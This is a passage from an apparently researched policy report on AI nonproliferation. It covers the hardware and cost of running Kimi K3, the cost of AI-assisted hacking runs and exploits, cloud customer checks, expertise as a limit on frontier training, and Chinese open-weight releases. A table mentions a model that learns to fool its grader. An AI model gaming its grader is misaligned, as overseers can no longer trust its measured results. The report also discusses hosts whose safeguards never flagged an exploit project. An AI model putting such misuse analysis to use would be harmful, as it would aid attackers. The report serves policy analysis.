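memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them at four bits, or half a byte, each. The weights therefore take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 18 of them to hold the weights.

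In practice a user needs more chips. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), an account by the cloud company Hyperstack of running the model on its own H100s, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Some of the extra space holds scaling factors for the four-bit numbers. The larger size raises the minimum to 20 chips, but Hyperstack used 32. Its software splits every layer evenly, so the number of chips has to divide both the model's 96 attention heads (units that relate each token to the others) and its internal width of 7,168. Twenty does not, and the next number that does is 32.

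The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Hyperstack's cluster could hold about 140,000 tokens across all its users, although Kimi K3 can in principle handle a million in one conversation.

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to run a model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, says that Kimi K3 barely fits in one machine with eight B300 chips. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for running the model on two older types of chip, and AMD (2026) tested it on eight of its own chips.

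| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 (Hyperstack) |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 32 (NVIDIA) |
| Nvidia B200 or GB200 | About 180 GB | 16 (vLLM, NVIDIA) |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 (vLLM) |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 (AMD) |

Someone could therefore still run the largest open model on eight GPUs in a basement, as in Toner's example, but only with the most expensive chips on the market. Most people would rent chips instead. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, and the model was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started.

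### Why serving many users is cheaper than serving one

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are divided into separate blocks called experts. In each layer that contains experts, a small part of the network called the router picks 16 of 896 to process each token. According to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

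This design reduces the arithmetic a model needs, but not the memory. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3 needs about 2.1 × 10^11 operations per token, 27 times fewer than if it used all its parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to stay loaded. Processing 100 million tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about 15 hours if it had enough memory, so the other 31 chips are needed mainly to hold the weights.

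A cluster that serves one person is mostly idle. At each step the chips read the weights they need from memory, which takes about as long for one user's token as for several users' tokens. Each token uses only 16 of the model's 896 experts, so a provider has to process 56 tokens at once to average one token per expert. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company.

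Speed for each user also trades off against total output. Splitting each layer over many chips gives one user quick answers but leaves less capacity for others. With this method on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM ran Kimi K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user, and at 370 when a small helper model guessed several tokens ahead and Kimi K3 checked the guesses in one pass. Spreading the model's experts over a large cluster serves more people, but each may wait longer because the chips have to exchange so much data.

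*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways to arrange the chips and their network, and found that those exchanges took up 89% of Kimi K3's running time on average. The slowest arrangement took more than 15 times as long as the fastest. Smuggled chips connected with ordinary network cables can run the model, but much less efficiently than a proper data centre.

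This inefficiency makes private use more expensive. If Hyperstack's cluster generates 100 tokens a second for one user, which is generous given vLLM's results on much newer chips, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour at a cost of about $180 per million. Moonshot charges $10 per million for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model of the same size, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. Someone who wants nobody else to see their requests might therefore pay 18 times as much, though running several agents on the cluster at once would reduce the difference.

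### What harmful tasks have cost in tests

When AISI compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in July 2026, it also calculated the cost of its tests, which was small in absolute terms. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, in which a model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

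| Model | Simulated attack, 100 million tokens | Short task solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2, compared with Opus 4.6 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with Opus 4.5 | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so the real cost of the computing may differ. The prices for the simulated attack are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt had cost as much as a run on Opus, a completed attack would have cost about $850, although one success is too few for a reliable rate.

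An experiment with real software cost more. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the attacks on six Firefox versions mentioned earlier, which cost about $1,000 each. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what an outsider could have known when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

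The figure of $1,000 leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. Spread over six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. An attacker who reused the same preparation on each new version would bring the average cost closer to $1,000, unless the target changed. Firefox did change. The attacks on its latest versions also relied on a separate flaw, which its developer, Mozilla, fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success.

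Both sets of tests suggest that computing costs will seldom stop a criminal group from attempting an attack, but they don't show that attempts usually succeed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. But polls listed in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence that cheap runs do little harm, because GLM-5.3 had only been out since August and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments. Still, the polls would probably have detected a very large increase in successful attacks on ordinary people.

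### One successful run or thousands of agents

Some harms need only one successful run. A single exploit can give an intruder access to a hospital, and one set of correct instructions could help someone make a pathogen. Advice is especially cheap because it takes few tokens. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, an answer as long as a novel costs about a dollar. A chip shortage doesn't prevent this kind of misuse, and neither does a tenfold rise in price if the model is capable of the task.

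Other harms depend on scale. A fraudster might want agents to hold personal conversations with a million people, and an intelligence service might want to search most of the world's software for flaws or read a whole population's messages. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that the number of tokens a group can process over time will soon limit its hacking, rather than the number of hackers it employs. If so, chips will matter a great deal in a contest between states, since the side with more chips can try more attacks and check more of its own software.

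Computing power limits such campaigns less than one might expect. A rich criminal group could afford 10,000 attack runs, which would cost $460,000 at AISI's price for GLM-5.2 and $11,900 at its price for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The runs would use a trillion tokens in total. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so the campaign would use at most 2.5% of one company's daily traffic.

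Running 10,000 agents at once for months is harder. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the world's chips could support from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the main bottleneck in making those chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents, using the best current models, on the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027. Ten thousand agents would then use between a 3,300th and a 17,100th of that supply. The supply will surely be larger than the world's 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but even at that size, this share would be about 900 to 4,500 H100s. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $43,000 to $216,000 a day. A gang might pay that for a weekend, but few could afford it for a year.

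The limit is even tighter for a state that wants to run a model throughout its economy. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had the computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A country with the same weights but only a few thousand good chips could get just a tiny fraction of that work from them, so export controls remain useful even after the weights are stolen.

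Li and Bye also find that the same chips could run billions of agents using models that need less computing power. A shortage of chips therefore protects best against harms that require both many agents and the strongest model. Mass fraud probably doesn't need the strongest model, since a small one can already write a convincing message.

### Hard tasks need more computing

A model needs more computing for harder tasks because it reasons for longer, and each token of reasoning takes as much computing as a token of the answer. Users of Kimi K3 can set its reasoning effort to low, high or max. Moonshot measured all its published scores at max, so reproducing them requires the setting that uses the most computing.

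At the very top of its ability, a model may also need many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.1) / log(1 − s)

A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 independent attempts for a about a 90% chance of at least one success, which costs about $1,000 at $46 per attempt. At a 1% success rate, it needs 230 attempts, costing about $10,600, and at 0.1% it needs 2,300, costing about $106,000. A harm that requires only one successful run can therefore take thousands of attempts when the model is barely good enough.

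The real cost could be even higher because the attempts aren't independent. A model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will often fail the same way every time. Repeated attempts on a live network also give its defenders more chances to notice, but an attacker who practises on a private copy of the software can fail as often as the budget allows without anyone knowing.

The protection from high running costs is temporary, because the next model may need ten attempts at a task where the last one needed a thousand, and prices fall in the meantime. A commenter on MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress argues that what models do today costs very little in absolute terms, so if one of those tasks were catastrophically dangerous, it wouldn't really matter how much computing it used. Running costs can delay the use of a new dangerous ability, mostly by people with little money,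 but defences still have to be ready when the cost falls.

### Smaller models and home computers

The simplest way to reduce the hardware a model needs is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only a quarter of that at four bits. Yotta Labs points out that Moonshot has already made most of this saving by training the model to work at four bits. Compressing it much further would probably make it a good deal less capable.

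A patient user could also keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. The 104 billion active parameters take up about 52 gigabytes, and the server has to read them all for every token. If its memory delivers 300 gigabytes a second, the server can generate at most about six tokens a second. At that speed, a job that generates five million tokens would take ten days. Someone who needs one result could tolerate that wait, though it would be far too slow for a business with customers waiting.

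A smaller model is usually a better option. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, for example, takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. According to a copy of that study on Longterm Wiki, one RTX 5090 graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier.

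The finding is based on two science and general-knowledge exams, a combined index and a ranking by users' votes. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Small models also store fewer facts and may do worse on long tasks, and both weaknesses matter more in an attack than in a multiple-choice exam.

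Epoch AI's list of its work on open models showed no update of this measurement by late November 2026, and newer evidence is mixed. Tunguz's *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, an investor's blog post, reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs on a phone and matches GPT-4o, a leading model of two years earlier. By the post's calculation, matching GPT-4o's score on one coding test took 450 times fewer parameters after 23 months. However, OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, and the test is old and easy. Meanwhile, the best open models have become harder to run at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) says that being able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro is far from being able to run it at home, since even its compressed weights need about 1.4 terabytes.

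Some models can also run on mid-range machines. The programmer jyn estimates in *a year to fix security* that the hardware for a smaller, faster version of GLM costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, which a small criminal group could easily afford.

If Epoch AI's range still held, and also applied to hacking, a model running on a gaming card would match Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, by about April 2027 at the latest. The date is unreliable because exam results are a poor basis for that forecast. But a policy that relies on today's open models being too large for ordinary computers gains perhaps a year or two after their release. After that, the owner of an ordinary computer can run a comparable model without a supplier.

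### Checking cloud customers

Until then, most people who want to run a top open model need somebody else's chips. They can send requests to a company that hosts the model, or rent chips and load the weights themselves. A host receives every request, so it can look for attacks much as the developer of a closed model does, but a company that rents out chips generally can't see what its customers do with them.

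Hosts don't seem to be using this position well. Ament and colleagues ran their attacks on Firefox through commercial providers, including Z.ai itself, and never triggered a refusal or any other safeguard. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say that a real attacker's actions would have looked the same. This was one research project, and a host could reasonably have allowed it after checking who the customer was, but there is no sign that any host checked.

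A host can tell little about misuse from how much a customer uses a model. A run of 100 million tokens is one part in 400,000 of what Fireworks processes in a day, and even 10,000 such runs spread over a month would make up less than 0.1% of its traffic. To find them, the host would have to examine what customers ask, but many businesses choose open models to keep their data private. Even then, security companies that test their own clients' networks send much the same requests as criminals.

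Companies that rent out chips have to rely on knowing their customers. Hyperstack's instructions for running Kimi K3 mention only creating an account and entering billing details, though the company may make other checks. In *Kimi K3*, the rental marketplace Vast.ai likewise offers on-demand access to the class of hardware the model needs. The US Commerce Department never finished its 2024 rule on verifying foreign customers. November's export rule covers only Chinese companies, and its threshold is high enough to allow 23 copies of Kimi K3.

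An identity check that covered people running a single copy of the model would have to apply to anyone renting one machine with eight B300 chips, including many universities, start-ups and hospitals. Proving one's identity is a much smaller burden than getting a licence, and banks already require it to open an account. The check would deter some amateurs and give investigators a name after an attack. It would do less against organised criminals, who can use front companies, as chip smugglers do, or bribe someone with a genuine account.

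They can also steal computing capacity. Criminals have hijacked cloud accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency, and in 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves using stolen cloud passwords to run language models. At $64 an hour, 48 hours on Hyperstack's cluster would cost the victim about $3,100, which a large company might not notice until the monthly bill arrived. Spending limits and alerts for sudden changes in usage would catch some of these thefts, and they are easier to justify than a new law because honest customers want them too.

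Customer checks by American companies would also miss foreign clouds. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Even if they checked every customer perfectly, their checks wouldn't cover the remaining 29%, which equals more than four million H100s, enough to run over 130,000 copies of Kimi K3. Much of that capacity isn't for rent, but an attacker needs only enough to run one copy. The United States can pressure foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip sales, as it now does for those with Chinese tenants, but it has less influence over providers that use Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

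Customer checks are more promising against large campaigns. Few providers can supply thousands of chips for months, and most of them already investigate a customer who wants that many, at least to check that the customer can pay. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, providers can choose their customers, and an unknown company will struggle to outbid established ones. Governments could also require providers to find out who owns any customer this large and to report suspicious ones, with little burden on anyone else.

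Any fixed threshold for these checks would soon need revising. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore now supports more agents, so a fixed threshold based on chips or operations would let through a larger campaign every year.

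## Scarce expertise as a limit on who can build frontier models

A developer with enough chips still needs people who know how to train a model on them. Engineers take years to gain experience, and each can work in only one place at a time, so expertise might limit who can build frontier models even where hardware doesn't. But engineers can explain what they know, publish it or take it to another employer, and inspectors can't count that knowledge.

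### What a developer has to know

Anyone can learn published methods from papers and open-source software. Companies also record their unpublished methods in code and internal documents, but outsiders have to steal these methods, hear about them or rediscover them. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain only by doing the work. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains that people can't pass it on through documents or computer files alone, because nobody has put it fully into words.

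Frontier training draws on all of these:

| Part of training | Published | Mostly unpublished | Tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the model | Architectures, and rules for predicting how performance grows with compute | Results of failed experiments | Judging which gains in small tests will survive at full scale |
| Preparing data | General filtering methods, some open datasets | Exact sources, proportions and filters | Seeing from a sample that the data will cause trouble |
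| Running the cluster | Software that splits a model over many chips | In-house tools and settings | Telling a hardware fault from a bad batch of data |
| Reinforcement learning | The basic algorithms | Practice tasks and the programs that grade them | Noticing that a model has learned to fool its grader |

Companies are especially guarded about data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they usually limit what they share about how they acquire and process it.

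Some tacit knowledge can become public. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, when hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. A reader can learn from it what tends to go wrong but would probably still diagnose the next failure more slowly than someone who was there.

### The argument from nuclear weapons

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, so the world could lose the ability to build them. Their paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Much of the relevant physics was known by 1943, and the first plans for the laboratory called for 43 people. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as shaping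 plutonium and casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. One said that a new designer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful, and another estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Even the best computer models were approximations, and designers learned when to trust them by comparing predictions with real explosions. One designer tried and failed to write a classified textbook of the craft.

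The spread of the bomb fits this account. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain needed five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted, but lacked skilled people and still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if every country stopped designing and building these weapons for two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft.

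They acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. The countries that copied the bomb also had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the years they took don't measure the difficulty of design alone. And the first test of every overseas programme seems to have worked, which fits poorly with a theory that experience matters so much.

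The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, is even harder to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design. But they didn't have to build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill lay in building it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* makes the more modest claim that a lack of such skill makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure but is unlikely to stop it.

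### How far the argument carries over to AI

Like a nuclear test, a full-scale training run is expensive and rare, and it is the only sure check on predictions from smaller experiments. Few people have led a full-scale training run, and those who have probably know things about how runs fail that aren't in any paper.

Building AI is much easier to practise than building nuclear weapons. A student can train a small model in an afternoon and learn something about large ones, whereas nobody can practise with a small nuclear chain reaction at home. AI work is also easier to copy, because two copies of a training program are exactly the same, while weapons makers struggled to produce two identical bombs from one design.

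Tools also replace skill over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. Similarly, a newcomer can now download training software that once took a specialist team to write. Rivals also learn from knowing that something works, as MacKenzie and Spinardi observe about nuclear weapons. OpenAI kept most of the method behind its first reasoning model secret, but others learned from its success where to look, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

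A developer with worse methods needs more compute to get the same result. A newcomer that needs ten times as much as the leader can either pay for it or wait about a year, given the ninefold annual fall in cost estimated earlier. Nobody has measured how much more compute a developer without experienced staff would need. The finding that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier suggests that differences in methods matter fairly little among the leaders, but they have all hired experts already.

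The argument that nuclear weapons expertise can be lost through disuse has little relevance to AI at present, because thousands of people use the relevant skills every day. It would matter only if most of them stopped for many years.

### Where the experts train and work

China trains many of the world's AI researchers, but the United States has employed more of the best ones than China has. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. In 2022, 47% of them had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

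In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used a public database of research publications to trace the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
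| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 171 of the 201 authors were at Chinese institutions at the time, and 15 were at American ones. Of the 49 authors with American ties, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. This is strong evidence that a company can get close to the frontier with mostly home-grown staff.

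The update is weaker evidence that the United States fails to keep researchers. It reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but a study of DeepSeek's staff mostly covers people who went to China and misses those who stayed at Google or Stanford. Measuring retention requires starting with people in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment did this for 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 of them still at one in 2025.

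The database may also have mixed up people with similar names. The 2025 study lists a Wenfeng Liang who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but published accounts of DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, describe a career spent in China. The study also places one author at a children's hospital in Boston. Such mistakes would tend to add foreign affiliations, so the true share of home-grown staff may be higher. Not every author is a researcher, either. Of the 197 people Zegart and Johnston count on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

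### Controls on people and secrets

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. A refusal can keep a student from learning in an American laboratory, but it also deprives that laboratory of a worker who would probably have stayed. In the best-known precedent, the United States detained the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on suspicion of communism and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

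Visa rules may also have the least effect on the people with the most valuable knowledge. An analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers to keep moving across borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder.

A non-compete clause forbids an employee from joining a rival for a time, but California, where most leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce such clauses. Google DeepMind has reportedly used them in Britain, for up to a year in some cases. A year is quite long in this field, since much of what the employee knew will by then be public or out of date. However, the company has to pay a skilled person to do nothing, and an American or British contract is hard to enforce against someone who has moved to Beijing.

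A company can limit what a departing employee can take by telling each team only what it needs for its own work, but researchers then repeat one another's mistakes. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists because it sped up the work. Klaus Fuchs took part in those discussions and passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors said he started in 2022, when a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents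 (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was then sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google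 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case may deter other employees, since even a short sentence ends a career in the industry. But more than four years passed between the first theft and the sentence, by which time any stolen method would have lost much of its value. The espionage law is also poorly suited to the problem, because a private company in China can use American secrets without any provable link to the state. And while prosecutors can charge someone for taking documents, they can't charge an engineer for using skills gained at Google.

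China restricts its own experts more directly. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. Separate September rules allow exit bans on people officials consider a danger to the country's industry or technology (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

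An exit ban is probably the most effective way to stop an expert from working for a foreign rival, but it severely restricts people who have done nothing wrong, and few democracies could or should copy it. It may partly backfire, since ambitious engineers now have a reason to leave early in their careers, before officials take an interest in them. It also keeps Chinese researchers from learning from others at foreign conferences.

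### What wears the limit down

Open technical reports make previously unpublished methods public. DeepSeek's first R1 paper described what had worked and two approaches that had failed, which can save a reader months of work. Such reports usually leave out the data and can't replace practice, but a competent team can use them to decide what to practise.

People who change jobs take with them know-how that isn't in published papers, and one experienced person can stop a team of hundreds from wasting a year on a bad idea. Dennis recounts that laboratories in the 1930s often couldn't build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the published papers until they hired a student of its inventor. Chinese companies also hire people for this kind of knowledge. In 2025 ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, in charge of its basic AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu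 from OpenAI.

AI systems may make scarce expertise less of a limit on who can build frontier models. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words that help novices. The leading laboratories hold most of the decision records needed to do this for frontier training, so they would benefit first.

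AI agents can also do the work themselves. They already write and debug much of the software that training requires, and if they learn to choose experiments well, a developer will need fewer experts. The owner of a closed model can deny rivals this help, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Fable 5. But research skill would then be a model capability like any other, so a developer without experts could wait for an open-weight model that has it.

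Automating AI research would make chips more important. A company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many automated researchers, or give each of them larger experiments. Automation could also make human experts rarer. People acquire tacit skill by working beside someone more experienced, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains, so a laboratory that gives all its junior work to AI may train few successors.

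### States, companies and small groups

Controls on expertise can't keep China from building frontier models, because it already has the experts and trains more every year. Controls might delay it by some months when an American laboratory makes an important discovery and keeps it secret. Rich countries with few experts, such as the Gulf states, can recruit abroad, though they compete with companies that pay extremely well. Scarce expertise limits poor or isolated states the most. Pakistan's A.Q. Khan reportedly promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, and Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. A pariah state with a warehouse of smuggled chips might have the same problem, at least until AI can run the project.

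A company's access to expertise depends mainly on what it can pay. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which shows both that the best researchers are scarce and that companies able to afford frontier training can afford to bid for them. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in 2023 and released a competitive small model within months. For most start-ups, the cost of chips would be a much tighter limit than the supply of people to hire.

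A terrorist or criminal group has almost no chance of assembling a team that could train a frontier model, but it has little reason to try when it can download a model whose safeguards others have already removed. The need for tacit knowledge may protect the public more later, when the group tries to turn a model's advice into a weapon. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin. A model that can monitor a novice's laboratory work and correct mistakes would remove some of that protection.

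## Open-weight releases from China and the limits of national restrictions

People who can't train a capable model can download one, and most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The US government has no authority over what those companies publish. Critics of nonproliferation conclude that restricting American models achieves little, because anyone the restriction shuts out can wait for a Chinese equivalent.

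### What the argument assumes

If an American developer keeps a dangerous model closed and a Chinese company publishes one about as good L months later, the American restriction keeps the capability from criminals and terrorists for at most L months. L has recently been between two and ten months, depending on how evaluators measure it. Just Security similarly argues that shutting down the development of American open-weight models probably couldn't slow China. It grants that export controls may buy time, but doubts that they can succeed when people all over the world modify and improve published models.

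The arithmetic is right, but it depends on Chinese companies continuing to release open-weight models. If they all stopped at some level of capability, an American restriction would remain effective until a developer elsewhere released a model equal to the restricted one. By the rough estimate given earlier, removing Chinese models would have doubled the open-weight lag in early December.

However, the delay ends as soon as one company publishes its weights. Suppose five Chinese companies could each match a dangerous American model, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding its weights. The chance that all five withhold them is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Beijing's policy matters more than any single company's because the government could order all five to wait, rather than leaving the outcome to five separate decisions.

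### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Publishing a good model is effective advertising. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026), who edits Stanford's DigiChina Project, points out that the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 showed other start-ups how an open release could help them find investors and staff. Businesses that build on Alibaba's open Qwen models may also buy Alibaba's cloud services. But The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that a laboratory can lose money by giving a model away, and that the decision whether to do so can divide its staff.

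Chinese companies are also short of chips, which Webster argues makes it hard for them to serve customers while training the next model. When a company publishes a model's weights, hosts in other countries can run the model on their own chips. American chip controls slow Chinese developers at the frontier, as intended, but may therefore also encourage them to release their models openly.

Alibaba's behaviour partly fits this explanation. It is a large cloud provider with more capacity than the start-ups, and earlier in 2026 it kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 behind its API. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial. But Alibaba published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8, so a company with plenty of servers doesn't necessarily keep its best models closed.

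The state encourages openness too. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China say that China's State Council has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. The committees describe this as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) are more cautious, finding that government support played a substantial role in the success of open models but wasn't the only cause, and that there is no guarantee it will continue.

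Companies have started to attach conditions to their releases. According to the House report, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba want a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models. These terms won't deter criminals. If hosts pay, the terms may even make open release more sustainable, because developers would earn money from models running on other companies' computers.

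### What Beijing has said about openness and control

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster thinks some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risk. Xi offered four views on AI development, the second of which was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability." The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models.

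Chinese law already requires regulators to give development and security equal weight. Webster thinks the government recognises that the two can conflict, insists on both, and hasn't yet decided how to balance them for open models. Other analysts interpret the government's position similarly. Trivium China (2026) expects Beijing to press its advantage in open models for as long as it can, but possibly with stronger controls on new releases. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models.

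Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, by law or by other means. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and he discusses what might change their minds.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead China to restrict open-weight releases. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens online has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so an AI-assisted campaign would probably be traceable. Chinese models also have some political restrictions trained into their weights.

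Attacks on Chinese computer systems are a more plausible trigger. But China is already very vulnerable to American intelligence agencies, which don't need a Chinese model. A release adds to the danger mainly if it reaches attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China but lack only a good enough model. Webster isn't sure there are many such attackers.

A demonstration that a model could help someone create a new pathogen might alarm officials more. Even then, they could require cleaner training data or better refusals and allow the weights to be released.

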